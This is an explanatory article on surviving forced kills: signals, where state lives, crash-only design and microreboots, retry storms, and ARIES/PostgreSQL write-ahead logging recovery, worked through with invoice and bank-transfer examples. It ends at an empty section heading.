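# Crash-only software, idempotent operations and checkpointing for forcibly killed processes

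## What a hard kill does to a running program

Crash-only software, idempotent operations and checkpointing are techniques for writing programs that can die at any moment without doing damage. Crash-only software stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering from a crash. Running an idempotent operation a second time has no further effect. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computation's state, from which the computation can later resume. All three techniques are designed for programs that get no warning of a power cut, an operating system crash or a forced kill by an operator.

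Database and systems programmers have worked on this problem for decades. It has become more urgent with AI agents, programs in which a language model picks the next action and other software carries it out. An operator may need to stop an agent halfway through a task, and by then the agent may have spent money or sent email.

### Processes and signals

A process is a running program. The operating system loads the program's instructions from a file into memory, gives the process a number, and keeps track of its open files and network connections. A process cannot access the disk or the network directly and has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel keeps running after the process dies, so any data the process had already handed to it is not lost with the process.

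On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, an operator ends a process by sending it a signal, a numbered message that the kernel delivers. By default, the shell command `kill` sends SIGTERM, which the GNU manual on signals describes as the normal way to "politely ask a program to terminate". A program can contain a handler for SIGTERM, which is code that runs when the signal arrives. In a graceful shutdown, the handler typically saves the program's state, deletes its temporary files and then lets the process end.

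A program can block or ignore SIGTERM instead of handling it, and a handler can have bugs. In a common design, the handler only sets a flag for the main part of the program to check, and if the main part is stuck, it never checks the flag.

A program cannot handle, block or ignore SIGKILL, the signal sent by `kill -9`. The kernel stops the process and reclaims its memory without running any more of the program's own code. GNU recommends SIGKILL as a last resort, after SIGTERM or Ctrl-C, and considers a process that survives it evidence of an operating system bug.

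An operator needs this second signal because SIGTERM depends on the program responding correctly, and the programs that most need stopping are often malfunctioning. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) groups `kill -9` with turning off the physical or virtual machine on which the program runs (a virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one). "Hard kill" covers all of these methods. Each acts from outside the program and runs none of its code, so it does not rely on the program behaving correctly. The paper makes this power-off switch a design principle. An operator can also use it to stop a program that is working correctly but doing something nobody wants.

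A hard kill is fast but not quite instantaneous, because the kernel still has to close the process's files. This can involve waiting for output to drain, according to the *_exit* page of CheriBSD, a research version of the Unix system FreeBSD. Another kill during that wait has no effect, since the process is already dying.

Second, killing a process does not kill the processes that it started. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *_EXIT(3P)*, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, states that termination from any cause does not directly end a process's children, which pass to a special system process instead. PostgreSQL's *Shutting Down the Server* advises against using SIGKILL to shut down the database server partly for this reason. The main server process cannot pass the signal on to its subprocesses, so an administrator may have to kill them by hand. The main process also leaves behind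 shared memory that it would normally release.

### Where the state lives

A program's state is everything it would need to carry on. Any hard kill destroys the part held in the process's own memory, including its variables, the results it has received and its place in the task. It also destroys some output that the program appears to have written already, because standard programming libraries collect small pieces of output in memory and pass them to the kernel in batches.

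When a program passes data to the kernel with the system call `write`, the data go into the operating system's cache, where other programs can read them even if they aren't yet on disk. According to the Linux manual page *write(2)*, a successful return does not guarantee that the data have reached the disk. A `kill -9` after `write` returns does not lose the data, because the kernel still holds them and will write them to disk later. A kernel crash before then does lose them.

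A program can close that gap by calling `fsync`, which sends a file's data to the storage device and waits until the device reports that the transfer is complete. This may not be enough for a newly created file. According to the Linux manual's *fsync(2)*, the directory entry that holds the file's name needs a separate `fsync`. Without it, a crash can leave the file's contents on disk with no file name that leads to them.

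Disk controllers and drives have their own caches, below the operating system's. PostgreSQL's manual describes controllers that accept data immediately, hold it in memory and send it to the drive later. A power failure erases that memory unless the controller card has a battery. `fsync` is meant to flush these caches too, though some storage loses data that it has already reported safe.

The last place is other people's systems. If the program has told a bank to transfer money, nothing that happens to the program's own machine will reverse the transfer. Such a change is called an external effect.

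| Where the data are | After `kill -9` | After an operating-system crash | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process's own memory | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The operating system's cache | Safe | Lost | Lost |
| A volatile cache in the controller or drive | Safe | Normally safe | Lost, unless a battery protects it |
| The disk itself | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Another organisation's system | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

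State is durable if it survives both the death of the process and the loss of power, and volatile otherwise. The table also shows that hard kills differ in what they destroy. Destroying a virtual machine takes down the operating system inside it along with the program, so its effect on the program is closer to the middle column than to the first. `kill -9` is the mildest case, so software tested only with it has not been tested against the more destructive kills.

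SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, shows the difference in practice. The forum thread *Process vs OS level durability (sync=NORMAL, WAL)* quotes SQLite's documentation as saying that, with the two settings in the thread's title, a completed transaction (a group of changes that belong together) survives an application crash but "might roll back following a power loss or system crash". A looser setting, `synchronous=OFF`, leaves the timing of disk writes to the kernel. A reply in another thread, *after crash loosing all records in a multi-GB table*, explains that if the operating system crashes before the kernel writes the data, the data never reaches storage.

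### An unprotected invoice

Suppose a program has to pay a supplier's invoice for 500 dollars, record the payment in a ledger file on its own machine, and email the supplier a receipt. The payment and the email go over the network to outside services. The programmer has written the three steps one after another without considering interruption. A graceful shutdown could let all three finish before the process ends, but a hard kill can stop the program at any point, including partway through a step.

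If the kill comes before the payment, no money has moved and the ledger has no entry. This is harmless as long as somebody starts the job again. But if the instruction to pay existed only in the process's memory, nothing on disk shows that there was a job, and the first sign of trouble is a reminder from the supplier.

If a program is killed while sending a payment request, the outcome depends on how far the request had got. If it was still only in the process's memory, it is never sent. If the program had already handed it to the kernel, it may well still be sent after the process has ended. According to the Linux manual's *socket(7)*, when a connection closes because its process exits, it "always lingers in the background" while the kernel tries to send what is still in the queue. POSIX requires connections to be closed in the same way however the process ended, so the same should apply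 after a kill.

The kill may also come after the request has reached the payment service, which then takes the 500 dollars and sends a confirmation that no process receives. The ledger is blank in each of these cases. Programmers call it an ambiguous outcome when a caller sends a request, gets no answer, and cannot tell whether the request took effect.

If the kill comes after the payment is confirmed but before the program records it, the confirmation is lost because it was only in the process's memory, and the ledger has no entry for the payment. If the program then starts over, it pays the supplier a second time, for a total of 1,000 dollars instead of 500. If it doesn't start over, the books are off by 500 dollars because the first payment was never recorded.

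A kill at any point before the program records the payment leaves the same ledger, so the restarted program can't tell from it whether the money moved. Starting over is correct if the kill came before the payment, but it pays twice if the kill came after and may pay twice if it came during. Recording the payment before making it doesn't help, because a kill between the two steps leaves a ledger that shows a payment nobody made. The program has to learn whether the payment went through from another source, such as the payment service.

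A kill can also leave a record partly written. A program that writes a ledger line in several calls can die between two of them, and even a single `write` may transfer only part of its data. The line for a 500-dollar payment might then end at "paid 50", which is arguably worse than no line because it can be mistaken for a 50-dollar payment.

If the kill comes after the program records the payment but before it emails the receipt, the money and the ledger agree, but the supplier has no receipt. If the restarted program skips every invoice that the ledger marks as paid, it will never send the receipt. If it doesn't check the ledger, it will pay the invoice twice. The damage is smaller in this case, but the stored data doesn't show that the receipt is missing.

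A power cut at this same moment can be much worse than a `kill -9`. If the ledger line had reached only the operating system's cache, it is lost, and the program restarts with no record of the completed payment.

### Atomic, durable, recovery

A change is atomic if, after an interruption at any point, either all of it has taken effect or none of it has. Writing the ledger line is not atomic, because a kill can leave the line half-written. Paying and recording the payment is not atomic either, and it is harder to fix because the two steps happen on machines belonging to different organisations.

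A change is durable if it persists after the system reports it complete. PostgreSQL's *Reliability and the Write-Ahead Log* says that a completed transaction's data should be in storage that is safe from power loss, operating-system failure and any hardware failure except that of the storage itself.

The article *sqlite fsync* quotes SQLite's creator describing a mode in which transactions stay atomic through a power failure but may not be durable. The latest transaction may be lost when the power returns, but only as a whole. A ledger kept this way might be missing one payment, but it would have no garbled lines.

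Recovery is the work that software does at its next start to return its data on disk to a correct state. PostgreSQL, for instance, recovers from an emergency shutdown by replaying a log of changes it wrote before it stopped. A program is crash-safe if recovery will return it to a correct state no matter when an operator kills it. The invoice program's recovery would also have to find out which of its requests to outside services took effect, and it cannot determine this from the local disk alone, however carefully the program writes to it.

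### Four meanings of "harmless"

Somebody who claims that killing a program is harmless may have any of four things in mind.

- Stored data stay consistent. The ledger contains whole lines, and the program can open it after the kill.
- Work can resume without loss or repetition. The supplier ends up with 500 dollars and one receipt.
- Nothing further happens after the kill. No payment goes out from the kernel's queue, and no child process carries on with the next invoice.
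- The process does not come back unasked. It stays down until somebody with the authority to do so starts it again.

Each of these can hold while the others fail. An invoice program that keeps its ledger in a flawless database satisfies the first and can still pay twice. A program that pays exactly once may do so two seconds after the operator pressed the stop button. The late payment is fine if the company wants the invoice paid, but it is a failure if the operator was trying to stop a fraudulent one.

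Getting a program to resume its work even conflicts with keeping it down. In Candea and Fox's design, a component that doesn't answer in time counts as failed. A recovery agent, here a piece of supervising software, may then crash and restart it, and the components waiting for an answer can resubmit their requests. The design was meant for Internet services with stringent availability demands, where almost every stop is a fault to repair as fast as possible. An operator who has killed a program on purpose needs the supervising software not to restart it.

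## Crash-only design and microreboots

Around 2000, an administrator could shut down a typical Internet service cleanly, but the service could also hang, crash or lose power. Candea and Fox argued in 2003 that software has to be at least as ready for a crash as for a clean shutdown, because nobody, not even the makers of telephone switches and mainframes, can guarantee that a large system will never crash. A program that already survives crashes doesn't need a clean shutdown to protect its data, so they questioned why programmers should maintain a second way to stop it.

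Candea and Fox proposed dropping clean shutdown and summed up the design as "stop = crash" and "start = recover". Crash-only is a stronger property than crash-safe. They counted many databases of the time as crash-safe because a crash lost no data, but most recovered too slowly to be crash-only.

### The case against a clean shutdown

Programmers often keep a clean shutdown procedure so that software can run faster. Many Unix file systems, for instance, held metadata updates in memory to avoid slow disk writes. A crash left the disk inconsistent and required a lengthy repair, which sometimes failed. Candea and Fox considered this tradeoff reasonable for systems that must be fast but bad for those that must stay available, because crashes are inevitable.

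A clean shutdown also takes time. When a machine reboots cleanly, users wait for it to shut down and then start, while after a crash they wait only for it to recover. Candea and Fox timed clean reboots and crash recoveries on three systems.

| System | Clean reboot | Crash reboot |
|---|---|---|
| RedHat 8 (Linux, with the ext3 file system) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0 (a server for Java applications) | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
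| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

They called this a "casual comparison" and reported that no important data were lost. It is weak evidence, because they tested only three systems and didn't report what each was doing when it crashed, but it does show that an orderly exit can be the slower option.

Their better argument, I think most programmers would agree, concerns testing.

Recovery code has to run flawlessly, but it is often unreliable because it handles rare situations that developers find hard to simulate. A crash-only system runs its recovery code at every start, so bugs in that code should show up in ordinary use. Developers also have less recovery code to write if the operator turns every detected problem into a crash, because a component then only has to recover from one kind of failure.

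The design came out of recovery-oriented computing, a research programme that David Patterson and Armando Fox led from 2001 to 2006. Fox's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* defines availability as MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to recover is available 99.9 percent of the time. Either making failures ten times rarer or cutting recovery to six minutes raises that to 99.99 percent. The programme focused on shortening recovery time, whereas most earlier work had tried to make failures rarer.

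### What a crash-only system needs

Candea and Fox listed properties that they considered sufficient, though not always necessary, for a system to be crash-only. In 2003 they knew of no system that had them all.

The application keeps only the program logic and puts all important lasting state in dedicated state stores, such as databases. The stores must be crash-only too, or the problem of recovering from a crash just moves from the application to the stores. Candea and Fox's example was the original Postgres design of 1987, which never overwrote old data and therefore only had to mark unfinished transactions as aborted after a crash. They also wanted each store to be no more powerful than its job requires. A shopping cart has one user and lasts a few minutes, so it doesn't need a full database.

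Components need externally enforced boundaries, such as those between separate processes or virtual machines. Without them, a failing component can damage its neighbours and cannot be restarted separately.

Every call from one component to another has a timeout, and the recovery agent may restart a component that misses it. The restarted component may have been healthy, but Candea and Fox accepted that risk because leaving a faulty component running may do more harm than rebooting a healthy one.

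Components lease resources instead of owning them, and a lease runs out unless the holder renews it. Without leases, a component that died could leave its resources locked indefinitely. A free email provider might keep an account's data for six months after the last login. Leases also apply to processor time. For example, PHP, a language for web pages, kills scripts that run too long.

Each request carries everything a component needs to process it, so that a newly started instance can take over from a dead one. The request also carries a time-to-live, after which no component should process it, and a flag indicating whether it is idempotent.

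### One request during a reboot

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks to see her shopping cart. The application server splits the request in two and sends one part to a component that reads the cart from a session store. The store has stopped responding, so the recovery agent kills and restarts it after a timeout. The agent doesn't need to check whether the store was already dead, because killing a dead process has no effect.

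Meanwhile the waiting component receives a RetryAfter(n) exception, where n is the estimated recovery time in milliseconds. It checks the request's idempotency flag and time-to-live. Looking at a cart is idempotent, so if enough time remains, the component sends the request again, and the customer notices only a short delay. If the time has run out, the failure passes back up the chain until a component resubmits the request or the web server sends the customer's browser an instruction to try again later.

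A request to pay a 500-dollar invoice would need different handling, because paying twice is not the same as paying once. Candea and Fox offered three options for such requests: roll the operation back, apply a compensating operation, or tolerate the inconsistency that a retry causes. They also restricted the design to installations inside one data centre and under one administration, which excludes another company's payment service.

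### The auction experiment

In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested the idea at a finer scale. A microreboot restarts a single component of a process while the rest keeps running. Companies would not share their applications, so the team converted RUBiS, an auction site that Rice University had modelled on eBay, into a crash-only version called eBid. It ran on JBoss, which hosts all of an application's components in one process. eBid kept long-term data in a MySQL database and session data, such as a user's current selections, in a separate store.

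Five hundred simulated users browsed, bid and sold, pausing seven seconds on average between clicks. The team found no published study of faults in such systems, so it followed the advice of colleagues in industry and injected deadlocks, infinite loops, memory leaks, exceptions and corrupted data. One detector also sent each request to a second, healthy copy of the site and compared the answers, which exposed faults as subtle as a changed dollar amount in a bid. A recovery manager then tried the smallest reboot first, starting with individual components and moving on to the web component, the whole application, the server process (with `kill -9`) and the operating system. If none of these worked, it called a human.

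| What the manager restarted | Average time to recover |
|---|---|
| One component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| A group of five interdependent components | 0.83 seconds |
| The whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process | 19.1 seconds |

In the main comparison, the team injected three faults, ten minutes apart. Process restarts led to 11,752 failed requests and microreboots to 233, a reduction of 98 percent. Microreboots did better partly because they were faster and let the other components keep serving users. The set-up also contributed to the gap, because the session store sat inside the server process, so a process restart erased every user's session and requests kept failing afterwards. The team acknowledged that a store on separate machines would have prevented those later failures. In an earlier test on the original RUBiS, described in *End-User Effects of Microreboots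 in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, Candea and Fox found a smaller benefit, with 65 percent fewer failed requests than with a process restart.

Fast recovery also makes false alarms more tolerable. A process restart lost 3,917 requests on average and a microreboot lost 78, so about fifty microreboots lost as many requests as one restart. Candea and colleagues calculated that even if 98 percent of alarms were false, recovering with microreboots would still lose fewer requests than recovering with process restarts and no false alarms.

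Retries masked roughly half of the remaining failures. When a request reached a component that was rebooting, the server told the browser to try again in two seconds. Failures when browsing categories fell from 20 to 8. The rest were requests already in the system when the reboot began. Waiting 200 milliseconds before the reboot let some of these finish and cut the category-browsing failures to zero. The wait is in effect a very short graceful shutdown, and it helps only if the component can still do its work.

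### Rebooting before the failure

Software rejuvenation means rebooting a program before it fails, usually because it is slowly using up a resource such as memory. Some of the largest financial companies in the United States rebooted their Java servers every day for this reason. Candea and colleagues made two components of eBid leak memory. Whenever free memory fell below 35 percent, a monitor microrebooted components one after another. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the monitor restarted the whole process.

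Candea (2005), in *Crash-Only Software and Microreboot*, reported a smaller advantage in a run with 350 simulated users, with 1,049 failed requests against 4,317. He also ran the leaking server without rejuvenation. It hung before the end and served fewer than 29,000 requests, compared with more than 78,000 under either kind of rejuvenation.

### Faults that survived, and other limits

In the 2004 experiment, a microreboot alone fully cured 13 of the 26 kinds of fault tested. The team counted 19 as curable by rebooting a component or the web front end, but two of those needed no reboot because the fault disappeared after the first failed call. Four others left wrong values in the database that somebody had to repair by hand.

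The other seven faults lay outside the application's components. Damaged database tables needed repair. Memory leaks in the server process, flipped bits in its memory or registers, and bad results from system calls required a restart of the whole process. A leak outside the process required a reboot of the operating system. The external session store detected and discarded corrupted entries by itself.

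A microreboot can also clean up less thoroughly than a hard kill. In one of the team's tests, a component opened its own database connection, took a lock and shared the connection with a second component. Rebooting the first component left the connection open, so the lock stayed until the database session timed out. Killing the whole process would have closed the connection and released the lock at once.

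Candea and Fox had expected crash-only systems to lose throughput. In the 2004 measurements, throughput differed by less than 2 percent between versions of the server, but the test was weak. Its 500 users paused for seven seconds between requests, so they could send only about 71 requests a second. Every version handled roughly that many, so the users' request rate probably limited throughput. Moving session data to separate machines did raise the average response time, from about 15 milliseconds to about 28, which is too little for a person to notice but possibly too much for other software.

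The design also requires most requests to be idempotent, and to be short, because a reboot discards work in progress. Checkpoints can reduce the loss for long operations, but Candea warned that a checkpoint may preserve corruption that a reboot would have cleared. The design alone does not handle corrupted data or components that return wrong answers. Rebooting does little about a bug that recurs every time and cannot fix a botched upgrade. As a fallback for such cases, Candea suggested restoring an earlier snapshot of the whole system and replaying the requests logged after it.

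### When retries keep a system down

Candea and Fox noticed in 2003 that resubmitted requests can overload a component that is still recovering and make it fail again. Later research found that such an overload can become a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded after the brief disturbance that caused it has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave a common framework for these outages, which look different on the surface and are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) thought the paper important but its claim to novelty overstated, since control engineers and operations researchers had long known about similar problems.

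A retry storm can keep a service overloaded after the fault that started it has ended. Suppose a service can process 300 requests a second and normally receives 200, and its clients retry a failed request up to twice. A fault briefly halves the capacity, so requests time out and the clients send them again. In the worst case, every request now arrives three times, for a load of 600 a second. When the capacity returns to 300, the service still can't keep up, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

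Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, worked out how much load is safe. In their model a system always recovers once the disturbance ends if its normal load stays below

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C),

where C_norm is its normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example w_L is 3 and w_C is 1, so the service is safe below 100 requests a second. At 200 it is vulnerable, which means that it runs well until a large or long enough disturbance arrives. If clients may retry without limit, no load is safe. Operators often choose to run in the vulnerable range anyway, because staying below the threshold would leave most of their machines idle.

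The team searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 probable metastable failures, and added one from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The longest, at IBM, lasted over 73 hours. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. The reports often lacked detail and the team had to use its judgment, so the figures don't establish how common these failures are overall. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes them as rare, but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

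A metastable failure continues after the original fault is fixed, until engineers break the loop. In more than half of the incidents, they did so by shedding load, which means rejecting or slowing down requests. They can also add capacity or reduce retries. Huang and colleagues noted that engineers who don't understand the loop can't tell how much load to shed, which prolongs the outage.

Candea and Fox's design already included some of these remedies. It capped the number of retries, gave callers different waiting times so that they would not all return at once, and held new requests at the entrance during recovery. The time-to-live also helps by stopping clients from retrying a request forever. But retries can still multiply when each component has its own cap. If three components in a chain each try a call up to three times, a single request can turn into 27 calls at the far end.

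The timeout rule is a more serious weakness. When an overloaded component answers late, its callers report it as failed and the recovery agent may reboot it, which reduces capacity just when the system is short of it. A reboot can also help by emptying the queue, and operators in several of the incidents used reboots for that purpose. In the auction experiment, microreboots kept response times far steadier under doubled load than process restarts did. But the simulated users seem to have waited for one page before requesting the next, which limits how far a backlog can grow, so the experiment is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

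Predicting retry storms is still a research problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) reproduces a retry storm in a small executable model.

### What became ordinary practice

Timeouts and retries are now routine, and Isaacs and colleagues list them among the standard mechanisms for building resilient services. Keeping state in a database behind a largely stateless application was already popular in 2003. The evidence for the influence of crash-only design itself comes mainly from Fox, one of its inventors. He reports that engineers and researchers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies told the team that its fast-recovery techniques had strongly influenced them, and that Aster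 Data Systems built a crash-only database from the ground up.

Microreboots inside a process appear to have spread much less. Candea had foreseen the difficulty, since most existing software was monolithic and separating its state from its logic could cost more than the owner was willing to pay. Operators more commonly restart a whole process or machine, which doesn't require that separation.

Clean shutdown is also still in use. PostgreSQL can recover from a hard kill, but its manual still advises administrators to shut the server down more gently. Its crash recovery therefore runs mainly after accidents, an arrangement Candea and Fox wanted to end.

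## Write-ahead logging and database recovery

An operator can also kill the database behind a crash-only application in the middle of a change. Many databases survive this by recording each change in a durable write-ahead log before writing it to its place in storage.

### A kill between two page writes

A database divides its files into pages, blocks of a fixed size that it reads and writes as units. To change an account balance, it reads the account's page into memory, changes the copy there, and writes the page back to disk later. Until then the page is dirty, meaning that the copy in memory contains changes that the disk lacks.

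Suppose a transaction moves 50 dollars from account A to account B, and the two accounts are on different pages. If the database is killed after writing only one of the pages, the bank's books will be 50 dollars short if that page was A's, or 50 dollars over if it was B's. This can happen even if the database waits until the transaction commits (finishes for good) and writes both pages before reporting success, because it still has to write one before the other.

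Database designers use the terms "steal" and "force" to describe policies for when a database writes changed pages to disk. Under a steal policy, the database may write a page while the transaction that changed it is still running. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues at IBM, 1992) calls this policy very desirable because, without it, a busy page that always had an unfinished change from some transaction might never reach the disk. However, a crash can then leave uncommitted changes on disk, which recovery has to undo.

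Under a no-force policy, a transaction may commit before its changed pages reach the disk. Commits are faster because they don't wait for writes to pages scattered across the disk. But a crash can leave committed changes missing from the disk, and recovery has to redo them.

Recovery depends on two rules. The write-ahead rule is that the database may write a changed page to its place on disk only after the log records for those changes, or at least the parts needed to undo them, are in stable storage. Recovery can therefore undo any uncommitted change that reached the disk. The commit rule is that a transaction is complete only when all its log records, including the commit record, are in stable storage, so recovery can rebuild any committed change from the log.

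The database only appends to the log. To commit a transaction that changed forty pages, it needs to flush just one stretch of the log to disk.

### How ARIES keeps track

The IBM group built the recovery method ARIES (Algorithm for Recovery and Isolation Exploiting Semantics) on these rules. It has long been the standard for disk-based databases, according to *Moving on From Group Commit* (Nguyen, Alhomssi and colleagues, 2025).

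Every log record has a log sequence number (LSN), which is always higher than those of earlier records. A record for a change also identifies the transaction and the page, and contains enough information to redo or undo the change. That information can be the old and new values, or an operation such as "subtract 50 from the balance". Each record also points to the same transaction's previous record, so the database can follow a transaction backwards without reading the whole log.

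Every page stores the log sequence number (LSN) of its latest change. When the database changes a page in memory, it appends a log record and copies that record's LSN into the page before any other transaction can access the page. The page's LSN therefore shows exactly which logged changes the page contains.

ARIES also keeps two tables in memory. The transaction table lists each unfinished transaction, with the LSN of its latest log record and the LSN of the next record to undo if it is rolled back. The dirty page table lists the pages that may be newer in memory than on disk, each with a recovery LSN, the earliest point in the log that may hold a change missing from the disk copy.

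A crash destroys both tables, so ARIES periodically saves copies of them in the log as a checkpoint, which contains no data pages. ARIES writes a begin record, then an end record containing the tables, and finally stores the begin record's LSN in a fixed place on disk. Transactions keep running throughout, which is why Mohan and colleagues call the checkpoint fuzzy. If a crash comes before the end record reaches the disk, recovery ignores the incomplete checkpoint and uses the previous one.

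### Analysis, redo and undo

After a crash, ARIES goes through the log in three passes.

The analysis pass reads forward from the last complete checkpoint to the end of the log and brings the two tables up to date. Transactions that had not committed by the end of the log are "losers", and ARIES will roll them back. The exceptions are transactions spread over several databases that are waiting for a joint decision, which ARIES leaves pending. The next pass starts at the smallest recovery LSN in the dirty page table.

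The redo pass reads forward from that point. When it reaches a change to a page in the dirty page table, and the change isn't older than the page's recovery LSN, it fetches the page and compares the page's LSN with the log record's. If the page's LSN is lower, the change is missing, so ARIES applies it and raises the page's LSN to match. Otherwise the page already contains the change, and ARIES skips it.

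ARIES redoes even the changes of unfinished transactions (the losers) before undoing them. This brings every page to its exact state at the moment of the crash, so the undo pass can reverse a change without first checking whether the page contains it. Mohan and colleagues concede that some of this redo work may be unnecessary.

The undo pass works backwards through the losers' changes, newest first. For each change that it reverses, ARIES appends a compensation log record, which describes the reversal and points to the next change of that transaction still to be undone. Like any other change, the reversal raises the page's LSN. ARIES can redo a compensation log record but never undoes one. When it meets one during undo, it follows the pointer and so skips everything already reversed. (Despite the name, these records have nothing to do with business remedies such as refunds.)

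### Two crashes and two recoveries

In this example, accounts A, B and C are on three separate pages and hold $200, $100 and $30. Transaction T1 moves $50 from A to B and commits. Transaction T2 adds $10 and then $5 to C but doesn't commit. At the last checkpoint, no transactions were running and no pages were dirty. For simplicity, the numbering of log records starts after that checkpoint.

| LSN | Transaction | Change | Previous record |
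|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | A: subtract 50 | None |
| 2 | T2 | C: add 10 | None |
| 3 | T1 | B: add 50 | 1 |
| 4 | T2 | C: add 5 | 2 |
| 5 | T1 | Commit | 3 |

The database happened to write page A to disk right after record 1 and page C right after record 2, each time first writing the log up to that point. It never wrote page B. T1's commit wrote the rest of the log to disk, and then the power failed. The disk now has 150 in A, 100 in B and 40 in C. Fifty dollars of a completed transfer are missing, and C contains 10 dollars that no committed transaction put there.

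The analysis pass finds that T1 committed and that T2 is a loser whose next record to undo is record 4. It lists all three pages as possibly dirty, because the log doesn't show that the database had already written A and C. The redo pass therefore starts at record 1. Redo skips record 1 because page A already has LSN 1, and skips record 2 because page C already has LSN 2. Page B still has LSN 0, so redo applies record 3 and B rises to 150. Page C is missing record 4, so redo applies that too and C rises to 45.

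The undo pass then reverses record 4, which restores C to 40. It logs this as record 6, a compensation log record with a pointer to record 2. Suppose the database now writes record 6 and then page C to disk, in the order the write-ahead rule requires, and the power fails again before it undoes record 2.

At the second restart, the analysis pass finds record 6, which points to record 2 as T2's next record to undo. The redo pass applies record 3 to page B again because the updated page B never reached the disk. It skips the rest because page C already has LSN 6. The undo pass reverses record 2, which lowers C to 30, and logs this as record 7. T2 then has nothing left to undo, so ARIES writes an end record for it.

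| Moment | A (page LSN) | B (page LSN) | C (page LSN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transactions | 200 (0) | 100 (0) | 30 (0) |
| On disk after the first crash | 150 (1) | 100 (0) | 40 (2) |
| In memory after redo | 150 (1) | 150 (3) | 45 (4) |
| On disk after the second crash | 150 (1) | 100 (0) | 40 (6) |
| In memory after the second redo | 150 (1) | 150 (3) | 40 (6) |
| In memory after the second undo | 150 (1) | 150 (3) | 30 (7) |

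Account C holds 40 dollars on disk after both crashes, but the page lacks record 4 after the first crash and contains both record 4 and its reversal after the second. A recovery program couldn't distinguish these two states from the balance alone.

"Add 50" is not an idempotent operation, since running it twice adds 100. ARIES still makes redo idempotent by comparing LSNs. Once it has applied record 3 to page B, the page's LSN is 3, and a later redo pass will skip the record. If a crash destroys the page in memory before it is written to disk, the change and the LSN are both lost, and the next redo pass starts again from the old page. This works because the LSN is stored in the page and reaches the disk with the data it describes.

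Undo makes no such comparison and relies on the compensation log records. If ARIES had written page C with 40 dollars but had not logged the reversal, the second recovery would have undone record 4 again, subtracting 5 a second time and then 10, and left the account with 25 dollars instead of 30. If the second crash had happened before record 6 reached the disk, it would have done no harm, because the write-ahead rule would have kept the reversed page off the disk too. Recovery would then rebuild the 45 dollars and undo record 4 from there.

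Repeating an undo would also be harmless here if the log stored old balances, because setting C to 40 twice has the same effect as setting it once. But Mohan and colleagues wanted databases to be able to log operations, so that several unfinished transactions could add to the same balance at once. Restoring an old balance would then erase the other transactions' additions.

Before ARIES, IBM's IMS could undo the same change several times, and DB2, AS/400 and Tandem's NonStop SQL could also undo their own compensation records. Mohan and colleagues report that this caused severe problems for customers. ARIES writes at most one compensation record for each change, however often a crash interrupts recovery. A database can therefore calculate how much log space it must keep free to roll back all running transactions.

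### Opening for business before recovery ends

Crash-only design also requires fast recovery. The length of the redo pass depends largely on how long dirty pages have stayed in memory, so ARIES relies on background processes to write them out continually. During recovery, several processes can redo different pages in parallel, as long as each page's changes stay in order.

Undoing a long transaction can take a long time, so after the redo pass the database can lock the data that the losers changed and admit new transactions while it rolls the losers back. New transactions wait only if they need the locked data.

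Mohan and colleagues also mention that ARIES could roll a loser back only to its latest savepoint, a marker set partway through a transaction, and let the application continue from there. The database would then have to log enough of the application's state to restart it at that point.

### Torn pages

Comparing LSNs works only if a page reaches the disk whole. Drives commonly write in 512-byte sectors, so an 8,192-byte PostgreSQL page covers sixteen of them. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a power failure during the write can leave some sectors new and others old. Programmers call the result a torn page.

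A log of small changes can't repair a torn page. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Full page writes*, a typical log record is an instruction such as "delete tuple 7" (a tuple is a table row). To carry it out, recovery has to look up tuple 7 in the page's index, which may be garbage if the page is torn. A torn page may also have a new LSN but some old data, in which case redo would skip changes that the page needs.

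PostgreSQL solves this by copying the entire page into the log the first time the page changes after each checkpoint. Until the next checkpoint, it logs later changes to that page as ordinary records, which are usually ten to a hundred times smaller. Because the log reaches the disk before the page does, a power failure can tear only one of the two copies. If it tears the page, recovery replaces the page with the copy from the log. If it tears the log record, the record's checksum fails and recovery stops reading there, but the page is intact because the database had not yet begun to overwrite it.

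With this protection, every checkpoint on a busy server causes a burst of log traffic, which makes transaction rates rise and fall during long benchmarks. Recovery also can't take advantage of pages that reached the disk before the crash. In the example above, ARIES could skip the log records whose changes were already in pages A and C, while PostgreSQL would start from the full copy of each page in the log and replay every later change to it. PostgreSQL does avoid reading the old page from disk, which can save time.

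PostgreSQL's checkpoints also do more work than those of ARIES, because they write all dirty pages to disk. By default, a checkpoint starts every five minutes, or sooner if the log is about to exceed 1 GB, according to PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration*. More frequent checkpoints leave less log to replay after a crash, but they also add more full-page copies to the log, which offsets part of that reduction.

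InnoDB, the storage engine of the MySQL database, writes every dirty page to a separate file before writing it to its proper place. This involves more copying than in PostgreSQL, but it happens in the background, so transactions don't have to wait for it. Neither kind of copying is needed if the storage guarantees that each page is written either completely or not at all. According to the wiki, the ZFS file system should meet this condition when its record size is at least 8 KB.

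### SQLite's simpler log

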